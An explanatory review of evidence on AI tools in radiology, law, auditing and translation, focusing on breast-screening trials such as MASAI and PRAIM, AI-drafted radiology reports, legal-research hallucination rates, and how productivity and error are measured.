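# AI tools in radiology, law, auditing and translation: the evidence on productivity and errors

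## What do the tools do, and how are speed and error measured?

Radiologists, lawyers, auditors and translators use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that involves searching through a lot of material or producing a lot of text. Radiologists use it to look for disease in scans and to draft reports. Lawyers use it to research case law and to draft memos and contracts. Auditors use it to find irregular entries in a company's accounts, and translators start from its draft translation. A qualified person normally checks the result before it goes to a patient, client or court, so the final quality depends on both the check and the software.

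The tools fall into two groups. Predictive AI outputs a score or a label, such as a cancer risk from 1 to 10. Generative AI outputs new text or other content, such as a draft report or a translation. Most generative text tools run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce plausible continuations of the text they are given.

Breast screening is a well-documented use of predictive AI. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read the same mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which a program named Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 before any radiologist read it. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored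 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. The radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

Auditors use predictive AI at a similar point, between receiving the material and deciding what to examine closely. A journal entry is a single bookkeeping record of a sale, a payment or an adjustment, and a large company makes millions of them a year. The software gives each entry a risk score. An entry might score high because an employee posted it late at night on the last day of the financial year, in a round amount, to an account that employee rarely uses. The auditor then examines the invoices and contracts for the highest-scoring entries, since a high score alone doesn't prove fraud or error.

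In law, the typical generative task is drafting a memo. A lawyer types in a question and perhaps uploads documents, and the system returns a draft with citations, which the lawyer has to verify and rewrite. The main danger is hallucination, which is output that states something false or unsupported as fact. The best-known example is an invented court case, but Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, also count answers that cite a real source for a point it does not support.

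Many legal products try to limit hallucination through retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the language model with the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. A model may give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure judgment when it has no documents, but it can copy the right year from a database record included in its input. The method still fails when the search returns the wrong material. This happens easily in law because a passage with matching words may come from another jurisdiction or from a judgment that a higher court has since overruled.

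Translation tools produce a first version of the whole text, which the translator corrects against the original instead of translating from scratch. This is called post-editing, and radiologists now do something similar. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that drafted a report within seconds from the new radiograph, an earlier one for comparison and the reason for the examination. The radiologist edited the draft in the usual reporting software rather than dictating a report. Radiology thus uses both types of AI, at neighbouring steps. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into nine stages, from ordering a scan to following up the patient, and finds that most of the research is on image analysis and reporting, with much less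 on steps such as scheduling and billing.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a check separates cases with a problem from cases without one. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the problem that the check flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the check passes. Both can be high even when most of the cases it flags don't have the problem.

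Suppose 1,000 women have a mammogram, 6 of them have breast cancer, and the check has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. On average, it finds 80% of the 6 cancers, or 4.8, and misses 1.2. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 994 women without cancer, or 19.9.

| Average per 1,000 women | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| Passed | 1.2 | 974.1 | 975.3 |
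| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

In round numbers, the check finds five cancers, misses one and raises 20 false alarms, or four for each cancer it finds. False alarms outnumber the cancers found because 2% of the 994 women without cancer is more than 80% of the 6 women with it. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.5% for the two numbers to be equal. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 women had cancer, the same check would find 80 cancers and raise only 18 false alarms. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide when the problem is rare, because a check that cleared every woman in the first example would be right 99.4% of the time and find no cancers.

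*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, in which radiologists working with the AI had a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%. In the trial's earlier analysis, 861 recalls in that group found 244 cancers, so most of the recalls were false alarms. An auditor looking for a handful of fraudulent entries among millions has the same problem, because even a very small false-alarm rate can create weeks of work.

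Sensitivity is also harder to measure than specificity, because someone has to find out what the check missed. In screening, the missed cases surface as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, so the MASAI researchers had to wait until two years after the last women were screened to get their main result. Auditors seldom find out what they missed. Nobody knows how many false entries a real ledger contains, so researchers often plant errors in test data and count how many the tool finds. This measures performance only on the kinds of error they thought to plant.

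### Four kinds of evidence

In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases or which workers get the tool. In MASAI, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken the images. In law, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned students to complete legal tasks with OpenAI's model o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation), or with no AI. Chance makes the groups alike in everything but the tool, so a clear difference in results can be attributed to the tool more reliably than in any other design.

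A trial's result applies only to the tool and setting tested, though. Results from law students on a timed assignment may not hold for partners advising a client they have known for ten years. Small differences in the form of help can matter too. When Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave law students either AI highlighting or AI summaries of legal complaints, the highlighting cut their time by 30% and the summaries made no difference. Some trials are also designed to show less than readers assume. A tool can pass a non-inferiority trial without being better than the old method, because the trial tests only whether the tool is worse by more than a set margin. In MASAI, which was a non-inferiority trial, that margin was 20% more interval cancers.

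A before-and-after field study compares real work before and after people start using a tool. Huang and colleagues took nearly 12,000 radiographs that radiologists had reported with AI drafts and matched them with the same radiologists' most recent reports from before they began using the drafts. Such a study captures interruptions, difficult patients and clumsy software, which an experiment often leaves out. It is weaker evidence that the tool caused any difference, because something else may have changed in the same months and the first people to take up a tool may be those it suits best. Huang and colleagues also followed radiologists who did not use the drafts, which guards against mistaking other changes for the tool's effect but does little about the possibility that the tool suited its early users best.

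Benchmarks test the AI alone on a fixed set of tasks. Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal queries to commercial research tools and checked the answers by hand, and Barton, Sunstein and colleagues (2025) graded models on 100 cases for each of four jobs, including associate at a large law firm and primary care physician. A benchmark is the quickest way to compare products and learn which mistakes they make. It cannot show how many of those mistakes a professional would catch, or whether catching them would take longer than doing the work by hand. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, written for Insurance Thought Leadership by one of the researchers behind the Schwarcz trial, argues that testing whether AI can do legal tasks on its own is the wrong benchmark, and that studies should compare lawyers who use AI with similar lawyers who do not. That is the right comparison for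 a firm deciding whether to buy a tool, but someone deciding how carefully to check its output still needs the error rate of the AI alone.

Surveys can show how many professionals use a tool, what they use it for and whether they like it. They are poor evidence on speed and worse evidence on errors, because a person who missed a mistake cannot report it. Users' opinions can still help identify where a tool is useful. In an experiment by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), participants correctly guessed which legal tasks GPT-4 helped them with most. However, it is easier to guess which task benefited most than how many minutes the tool saved.

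### Why productivity figures differ

Researchers use "productivity" to mean several quantities. Radiology studies tend to measure seconds per report. The law trials measure quality points per minute, which combines speed with quality. Studies of accountants may count clients served per week, and studies of translators count words per hour. A percentage gain on one measure has no fixed relation to a percentage gain on another.

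Speed figures can be confusing partly because the same improvement gives a larger percentage when measured as extra output than as time saved. Huang and colleagues measured a fall from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds per report, which is 15.5% less time but means a radiologist could finish 18% more reports in an hour. The gap between the two percentages widens as the saving grows. For example, cutting the time by 50% increases output by 100%.

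Including quality in the measure increases the reported gains further. According to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), an account of an early version of the Schwarcz trial, Vincent AI cut the time for five of six tasks by 14% to 37% while raising productivity by about 38% to 115%. A 37% cut in time with no change in quality means 59% more work per hour. If quality also rose by 15%, the top of the range for that tool, the gain would be 83%. How the researchers average over participants can change the figure further. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, sets out grades from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, with overall quality as their average. A more serious problem is that dividing this grade by minutes treats a memo graded 6 as worth roughly two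 memos graded 3, when the grades show only that it is better. Better organisation can also raise a memo's average grade without any improvement in its legal accuracy.

Studies that measure time may be timing different things. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* includes one study in which a chest radiograph took 14.8 seconds to read without AI and another in which it took 34.2 seconds. The baseline was a median of 2 minutes in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* and more than 3 minutes in the study by Huang and colleagues, which also covered other body parts. Radiologists do not differ that much in speed, so some studies probably stopped timing when the radiologist had finished looking and others when the report was complete. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through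 Artificial Intelligence*, a review of prostate imaging, found that definitions of reporting time were too inconsistent for the results to be combined. MASAI counted readings instead of timing them, so it could not show whether each remaining reading took longer.

Speed measures also differ in how much of the job they cover. If writing reports takes a third of a radiologist's day, cutting that time by 15% frees 5% of the day. The number of clients handled per week is closer to what a firm cares about, but it also depends on demand, staffing and client size. Words translated per hour depends heavily on the text, since a washing-machine manual is faster to translate than a contract, and on whether the measure includes the final revision.

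### Why error rates do not compare across professions

Error rates from these fields can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. A 20% miss rate in breast screening is a share of the women who have cancer, a tiny fraction of those screened. Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of all the questions put to them. The researchers wrote those questions partly to expose weaknesses, so this is not the rate a lawyer would see in ordinary work. Translation researchers may count errors per thousand words, and auditors may care more about the amount of money misstated than the number of wrong entries.

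The fields also differ in how clearly a mistake can be established. A biopsy can settle whether a woman recalled after screening has cancer, but *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out that a legal filing has no single correct answer, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Radiology reports are also less clear-cut than a biopsy. When several radiologists graded the same reports for Huang and colleagues, they agreed unanimously on the clinical score in only 61% of cases. The same study also measured errors by the share of reports to which a radiologist later added a correction, which was about 0.1% with or without AI. Radiologists add corrections only after somebody notices a mistake, so a low rate may mean either careful work or undetected mistakes.

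Errors also differ in severity, which makes error rates hard to compare. One wrong word in a translation may be a matter of taste, or it may reverse a dosage instruction. Error rates are most useful for comparing work on the same task in one profession, marked in the same way, with and without the tool.

### The lag between tested and current models

Developers replace generative models faster than researchers publish studies of them. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated language models, many of them in medicine. The newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication. Of the publications from 2026 for which she could identify a successor model, 97% came out after the successor's release.

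Studies with the most careful designs tend to test the oldest models. In medical research, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, against 3 months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. Slow journals explain only part of this gap. Gabashvili found that models were already a median of 299 days old when journals received the manuscript, and that the journals then added 137 days. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of model. They found that 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, and that trials of models still under development were no further behind than other studies. There were only 22 such trials, so the finding is suggestive. Half of the randomised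 trials that named a model did not specify its version, so readers cannot tell which version the result applies to.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how outdated the models in studies are by their ability rather than their age in days. It uses an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the models in more than 12,000 papers, across fields including medicine and law, with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper trailed by 10.45 points, somewhat more than the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers do not give the test date, so the researchers usually had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that do, the gap was 3.52 points. Both figures show a lag, but its size is uncertain. The paper also estimates that about half of the abstracts draw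 conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested, which turns a result about one old model into a claim about current ones.

In the law trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, a typical case, students did the tasks in October and early November 2024, and the article appeared in a journal in 2026. Predictive tools often change more slowly. MASAI enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and its final results appeared in 2026. The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, which began in 2023, used a later version of Transpara than MASAI did, but with the same algorithm, according to the manufacturer. A result from MASAI may therefore still apply to software in use years later, which is rarely true of a result about a chatbot.

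An old test is weakest as proof that AI cannot do something, since a newer model may do it easily. Findings about how people work with AI may last longer. *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by the consultancy Midwest Frontier AI, makes this point about a trial of AI in law posted in April 2026, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that had already been superseded. Better models do not guarantee fewer errors in the finished work, because professionals may check less as the drafts improve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or against one's own evidence, could also let a larger share of the remaining errors through.

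## Does AI support in breast screening find more cancers with less reading?

Double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, catches cancers that one would miss. But it takes more of the specialists' time, nearly all the mammograms are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Radiologists working with the AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with 44% fewer readings. It is less certain how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed the women who had them.

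### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Nearly all had come for routine screening, and only 172 women opted out. The control group had standard double reading, while in the AI group a second radiologist read only the mammograms with Transpara's top score of 10.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software put 7.2% of examinations in the top risk category and gave about 1% an extra-high-risk flag. Radiologists were told to recall the flagged women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. They could see the risk scores while reading, and the researchers intended low scores to make them less inclined to recall healthy women and high scores to make them look more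 carefully. The trial therefore tested triage, scores and image marks together, and cannot show how much each contributed.

Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group. The table scales these figures and the trial's other main results to a programme that screens 100,000 women.

| Per 100,000 women screened | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Difference |
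|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 115,500 | 207,500 | −92,000 |
| Women recalled | 2,093 | 1,942 | +151 |
| False alarms | 1,455 | 1,447 | +8 |
| Cancers found at screening | 637 | 496 | +141 |
| Interval cancers | 155 | 176 | −21 |

Most of the reduction in reading comes from using one reader instead of two for more than nine in ten examinations. Nearly all the extra women recalled had cancer, so false alarms hardly changed, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 25.5% to 30.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in detection (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) ran from 9% to 51%. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a 20% increase, just short of statistical significance, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the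 tool better as the trial went on.

### What the interval-cancer result establishes

A screening programme can find more slow-growing cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so a higher detection rate doesn't by itself mean better screening. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, is a stricter test because these cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

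Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31%. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* is a similar review of 46 cases screened with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered, nearly three-dimensional picture of the breast. Radiologists judged 17% to be clear misses, saw faint signs in others, and found nothing visible in 41%. If the Swiss proportion is typical, a reader who caught every visible sign would cut interval cancers by about a third.

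In MASAI, Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88, which news coverage reported as "12% fewer". The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Relative to the control group's rate, that is between 62 fewer and 32 more women with interval cancers per 100,000.

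The trial's 20% margin corresponds to 35 more women per 100,000. The upper limit of the confidence interval, 18%, was just inside that margin, so AI-supported reading met the test for non-inferiority. Establishing a reduction would have required the whole interval to be below 1. The best single estimate is still a reduction, but if the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

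Much of the coverage went further than that. The ASCO Post's headline was *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, and *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) described "significant decreases". The expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, also advertises a 27% fall in aggressive interval cancers in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026). That figure comes from 43 cases against 59, which Gommers and colleagues reported only descriptively. If AI made no difference, 102 cases would still split at least that unevenly about one time in seven.

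Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase that came more from the extra cancers found at screening than from the fall in interval cancers. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. With 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, whether or not the woman needed treatment for it.

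### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM covered more than four times as many women as MASAI, with a different product and a weaker design. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of those to be normal, the program showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the decision or reject the alert. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

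Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or the ordinary one, so the groups were not randomised. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the AI viewer. The "normal" tags were already visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function useful for difficult cases, and because discussing a suspicious case with colleagues was easier when everyone had marked it in the same program. As a result, the control group had more than its share of suspicious examinations.

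The researchers learned of the habit during data collection and changed their analysis plan. They gave most weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, judging by which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI, raw | Control, raw | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
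| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In the adjusted figures, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were slightly lower. In the raw figures, detection was about 8% higher and recalls were 16% higher. Several checks supported the adjusted result, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where there should have been none. The result is still weaker evidence than one from a randomised trial, because it depends heavily on a statistical correction that cannot account for factors missing from the database.

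The safety net, which alerted radiologists after they had judged an examination normal, gives more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists, in turn, found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings, because two readers read each examination in both groups. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations in the AI group that were tagged as normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. But no radiologist in the study worked that way, and readers might behave differently if they knew that the AI had already removed the examinations it tagged as normal.

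### Other trials, and the results of late 2026

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, found smaller gains when it compared several ways of reading the same mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's gain was larger because its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks as they read, although the two trials also used different software.

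*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies published up to the end of 2025. In three randomised or paired trials, screening with AI support found 13% more cancers, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. In five non-randomised studies it found 22% more, with a narrower interval of 8% to 37%. The reviewers warn that confounding would produce this pattern, and they rely mainly on the randomised evidence.

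If AI replaces the second reader, someone still has to settle its disagreements with the remaining radiologist. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this arrangement on past mammograms from 50,000 women in England's National Health Service, with 22 readers settling 8,732 disputed cases. The combination of AI and human readers was non-inferior to two human readers. The readers dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who were later found to have cancer.

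The newest trial result, from ScreenTrustMRI, was published in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026 and concerns a different use of AI. Software called AISmartDensity picked out women whose mammograms were normal but whose images suggested a high risk of cancer, and the researchers randomised 1,315 of them to have an additional MRI scan or not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that they then counted "early detection failures": interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months there were 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without it. If the groups were of equal size, that is about 3 women against 17.

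That effect is large but based on a small number of cases, and most of it is due to the MRI. Every woman in the trial had a high AI score, so the trial did not test whether AI selects women for MRI better than breast density, the usual criterion. The researchers compared their result with DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and 4.1 in DENSE, which suggests that the AI selected women who had more to gain from MRI. The approach also adds work, because someone has to read an extra scan for each woman selected.

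### Are the extra cancers overdiagnosed?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She may go through unnecessary surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry, and no test can show that her cancer was overdiagnosed. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, because only some cases become invasive.

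Hernström and colleagues reply that MASAI's 76 extra cancers were mostly of kinds worth finding. Fifty-three were invasive. The AI group had 21 more cases of DCIS, of which 12 were high-grade and none low-grade. It also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. The European position paper takes the many small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit. But overdiagnosed invasive cancers would also be small and confined to the breast, which weakens that argument. The largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, with 100 cases in the AI group and 67 in the control group.

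Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, either at screening or in the interval between screenings. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so the 65 extra must be cancers found early, cancers that did not need to be found, or chance. If the AI found them early, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group, and large tumours should become rarer there. So far, 82 women in the AI group and 96 in the control group have had tumours over 2 cm, a difference that fits earlier detection but could easily be chance. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, said in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) that her team plans to study the next round.

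PRAIM gives more cause for concern. The adjusted rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that was not statistically significant. More than half of the additional cancers were therefore in situ. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean more overdiagnosis and expected to need two to three years of follow-up to find out.

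### One country, one product and experienced readers

MASAI took place in one region of Sweden, using mammography machines from one manufacturer and one AI product. Of its sixteen radiologists, fourteen had more than five years' experience and eleven read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. A less experienced reader working alone might defer more to a low AI score, and experiments have shown that wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced readers.

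PRAIM partly addresses this objection. It involved 119 radiologists, excluded none for inexperience, and used machines from five manufacturers. Detection also rose in PRAIM, but every woman still had two readers, so the study does not show that an inexperienced radiologist can safely read alone. In MASAI, sensitivity improved across age groups and breast densities. In extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hardest to see, sensitivity rose from 60% to 71.1%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

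The accuracy of AI still varies too much between screening programmes to be taken for granted. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone. On average, the AI had an 89% chance of scoring a random woman with cancer above a random woman without it, but they would expect that figure to fall between 73% and 96% in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its own system at 12 NHS sites, the scores had shifted from those in the earlier test data and the cut-off needed resetting.

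A new version of the same product can also change the workload. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Upgrading may therefore send more cancers to two readers without catching more of those that radiologists now miss.

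England launched a much larger trial, EDITH, on 23 November 2026. It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### No mortality data

No trial has shown that AI-supported reading saves lives. Such a trial would need very large groups and many years, because deaths from breast cancer are rare and come late, and the software would be obsolete by the time it ended. Lång argues in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure" of mortality, so lowering it would probably help patients. The reasoning is sound, but the MASAI trial has not established that AI lowers the rate. MASAI supports a more modest case for adoption: AI-supported reading is unlikely to raise interval cancers by much and, if each reading takes about as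 long as before, needs far fewer radiologist hours. That may be enough to justify adoption in a programme that cannot find enough radiologists. ScienceBlog reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already adopted AI, largely because of staff shortages.

### Would the result carry over to the United States?

In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the 44% saving from removing second readings does not apply. An American clinic would save time only if the AI made each reading faster, which MASAI did not measure. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But the tagged examinations were probably easier to read, and the researchers could not time the control group.

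The gain in detection is more likely to carry over to the United States. More than nine in ten women in MASAI's AI group had a single reader with AI, much as an American patient would, and the group as a whole had a higher detection rate than the group in which every woman had two readers. If two readers find more cancers than one does, the gain over a single American radiologist working without AI could be even larger. Ciurescu and colleagues' review also covers AI-STREAM, a South Korean study of single reading in which AI support raised detection by 13.8%.

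False alarms are harder to predict. Swedish radiologists in MASAI recalled about 2% of women, whereas American radiologists typically recall around 10%. AI prompts might lead radiologists who already recall many women to recall even more, or low AI scores might reassure them and prevent unnecessary recalls. Ciurescu and colleagues note that the computer-aided detection programs American clinics used in the early 2000s marked too many harmless spots, and that in a large study of community practice they did not improve accuracy and worsened it on some measures.

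## Do AI-drafted reports and detection tools help radiologists in daily practice?

In the MASAI trial, AI saved work because most mammograms no longer needed a second reader. Outside breast screening, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so a tool can save time only by shortening that reading or the report writing. Hospitals use generative AI mainly to draft reports, and predictive AI mainly to detect specific problems, with a separate tool for each, such as one for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists who used drafts finished their reports faster, although the evidence comes from non-randomised studies. Detection tools have found disease that radiologists missed, but many save no time.

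### From X-ray to editable draft

The system that Huang and colleagues tested at Northwestern Medicine, a network of 12 hospitals, starts running as soon as the radiographer has taken the X-ray. A server collects the new images, one earlier examination for comparison, and a few facts from the patient's record: the type of examination, the reason for it, the time since the earlier one and the name of the radiologist. The program puts the images into one square, with the old ones on the left and the new ones on the right. An image model turns the square into numbers that represent its visual features, and a small language model writes a report from those numbers and the facts. This takes a median of three seconds.

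The draft appears as a template that the radiologist can select, correct and sign. The researchers trained the model on their own institution's data. It covers every part of the body, whereas earlier models of this kind covered only the chest.

Radiologists edited the drafts heavily. In the median chest report, the words that differed between the draft and the final version came to 31% of the draft's length. For other body parts, the figure was 63%. HealthDay's *AI can boost radiologists efficiency without sacrificing accuracy* describes the drafts as "95% complete", which cannot refer to the wording. Many of the edits may have been stylistic, though, and the researchers found no sign that the drafts saved less time on the body parts where they were edited more.

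### Time and quality at Northwestern

Average reporting time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error on that saving was 21.5 seconds either way, so the true saving could be between 8 and 51 seconds. The researchers calculate that work which had taken 79 radiologist shifts would take 67 with the drafts. The average gain was 15.5%, but press coverage gave more prominence to a gain of 40%, which only some of the radiologists achieved.

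Other radiologists graded 800 of the reports, half from before the drafts were introduced and half from after, without knowing who had written them or whether the writer had used a draft. They used a four-point scale, from disagreeing with most of the report to finding everything correct, and the two sets of reports scored about the same. Radiologists later added corrections to 16 of the 11,980 earlier reports (0.13%) and 17 of the 11,980 assisted ones (0.14%).

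These checks would have exposed a large drop in quality but could easily have missed a small one. Suppose 1% of ordinary reports contain a dangerous mistake and AI drafts double that rate. A sample of 400 reports from each group would contain about four such mistakes without drafts and eight with them, a difference that chance often produces.

The time saving is also less certain than the number of radiographs suggests, because the hospitals did not assign the drafts at random. They introduced the drafts in phases, and radiologists with access could choose whether to use them. Huang and colleagues counted only radiologists who had used a draft at least ten times, so the results omit anyone who gave up sooner. That left 12 radiologists for chest X-rays and 15 for other body parts. But leaving out any one of them did not change the finding, and a comparison group who did not use the drafts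 showed no similar improvement.

Radiologists could also choose which X-rays to use the drafts for, whereas the earlier group consists of consecutive X-rays. If radiologists preferred the drafts for simple cases, some of the saving would reflect easier work. The two groups had a similar mix of body parts but may still have differed in difficulty, since a normal knee and a badly broken one count as the same body part.

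The data are from November 2023 to April 2024, and the language model had only 125 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. A newer model would probably write better drafts. Whether it would save more time depends on how much of the 160 seconds radiologists spend looking at the image, because a better draft shortens that part only if they look less carefully.

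### Larger savings on CT scans

The same group has since tried drafts for CT scans, which consist of many cross-sectional images and usually need longer reports. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes results the group prepared for a radiology conference, covering 52,230 scans, mostly of the brain, abdomen and chest. The researchers compared assisted scans from January to April 2025 with scans the same radiologists had read shortly before. The drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the time, which implies an unassisted report took roughly 24 minutes.

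That is almost twelve times the saving on X-rays, measured in minutes. The rate of later corrections did not change. But this is again a before-and-after comparison of radiologists who could choose whether to use the draft. Correction rates are also a weak test of quality.

### First Read and fewer discrepancies

Northwestern's drafts left quality about the same, but a newer product may have improved it. First Read, from the Israeli company Aidoc, drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. It is still investigational, and US regulators have not cleared it (Aidoc, 2026). Aidoc released results from more than 20,000 cases on 30 November 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Specialist radiologists graded reports without knowing which had started from a First Read draft, and noted discrepancies likely to matter clinically.

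| Reports with a clinically important discrepancy | Without First Read | With First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |

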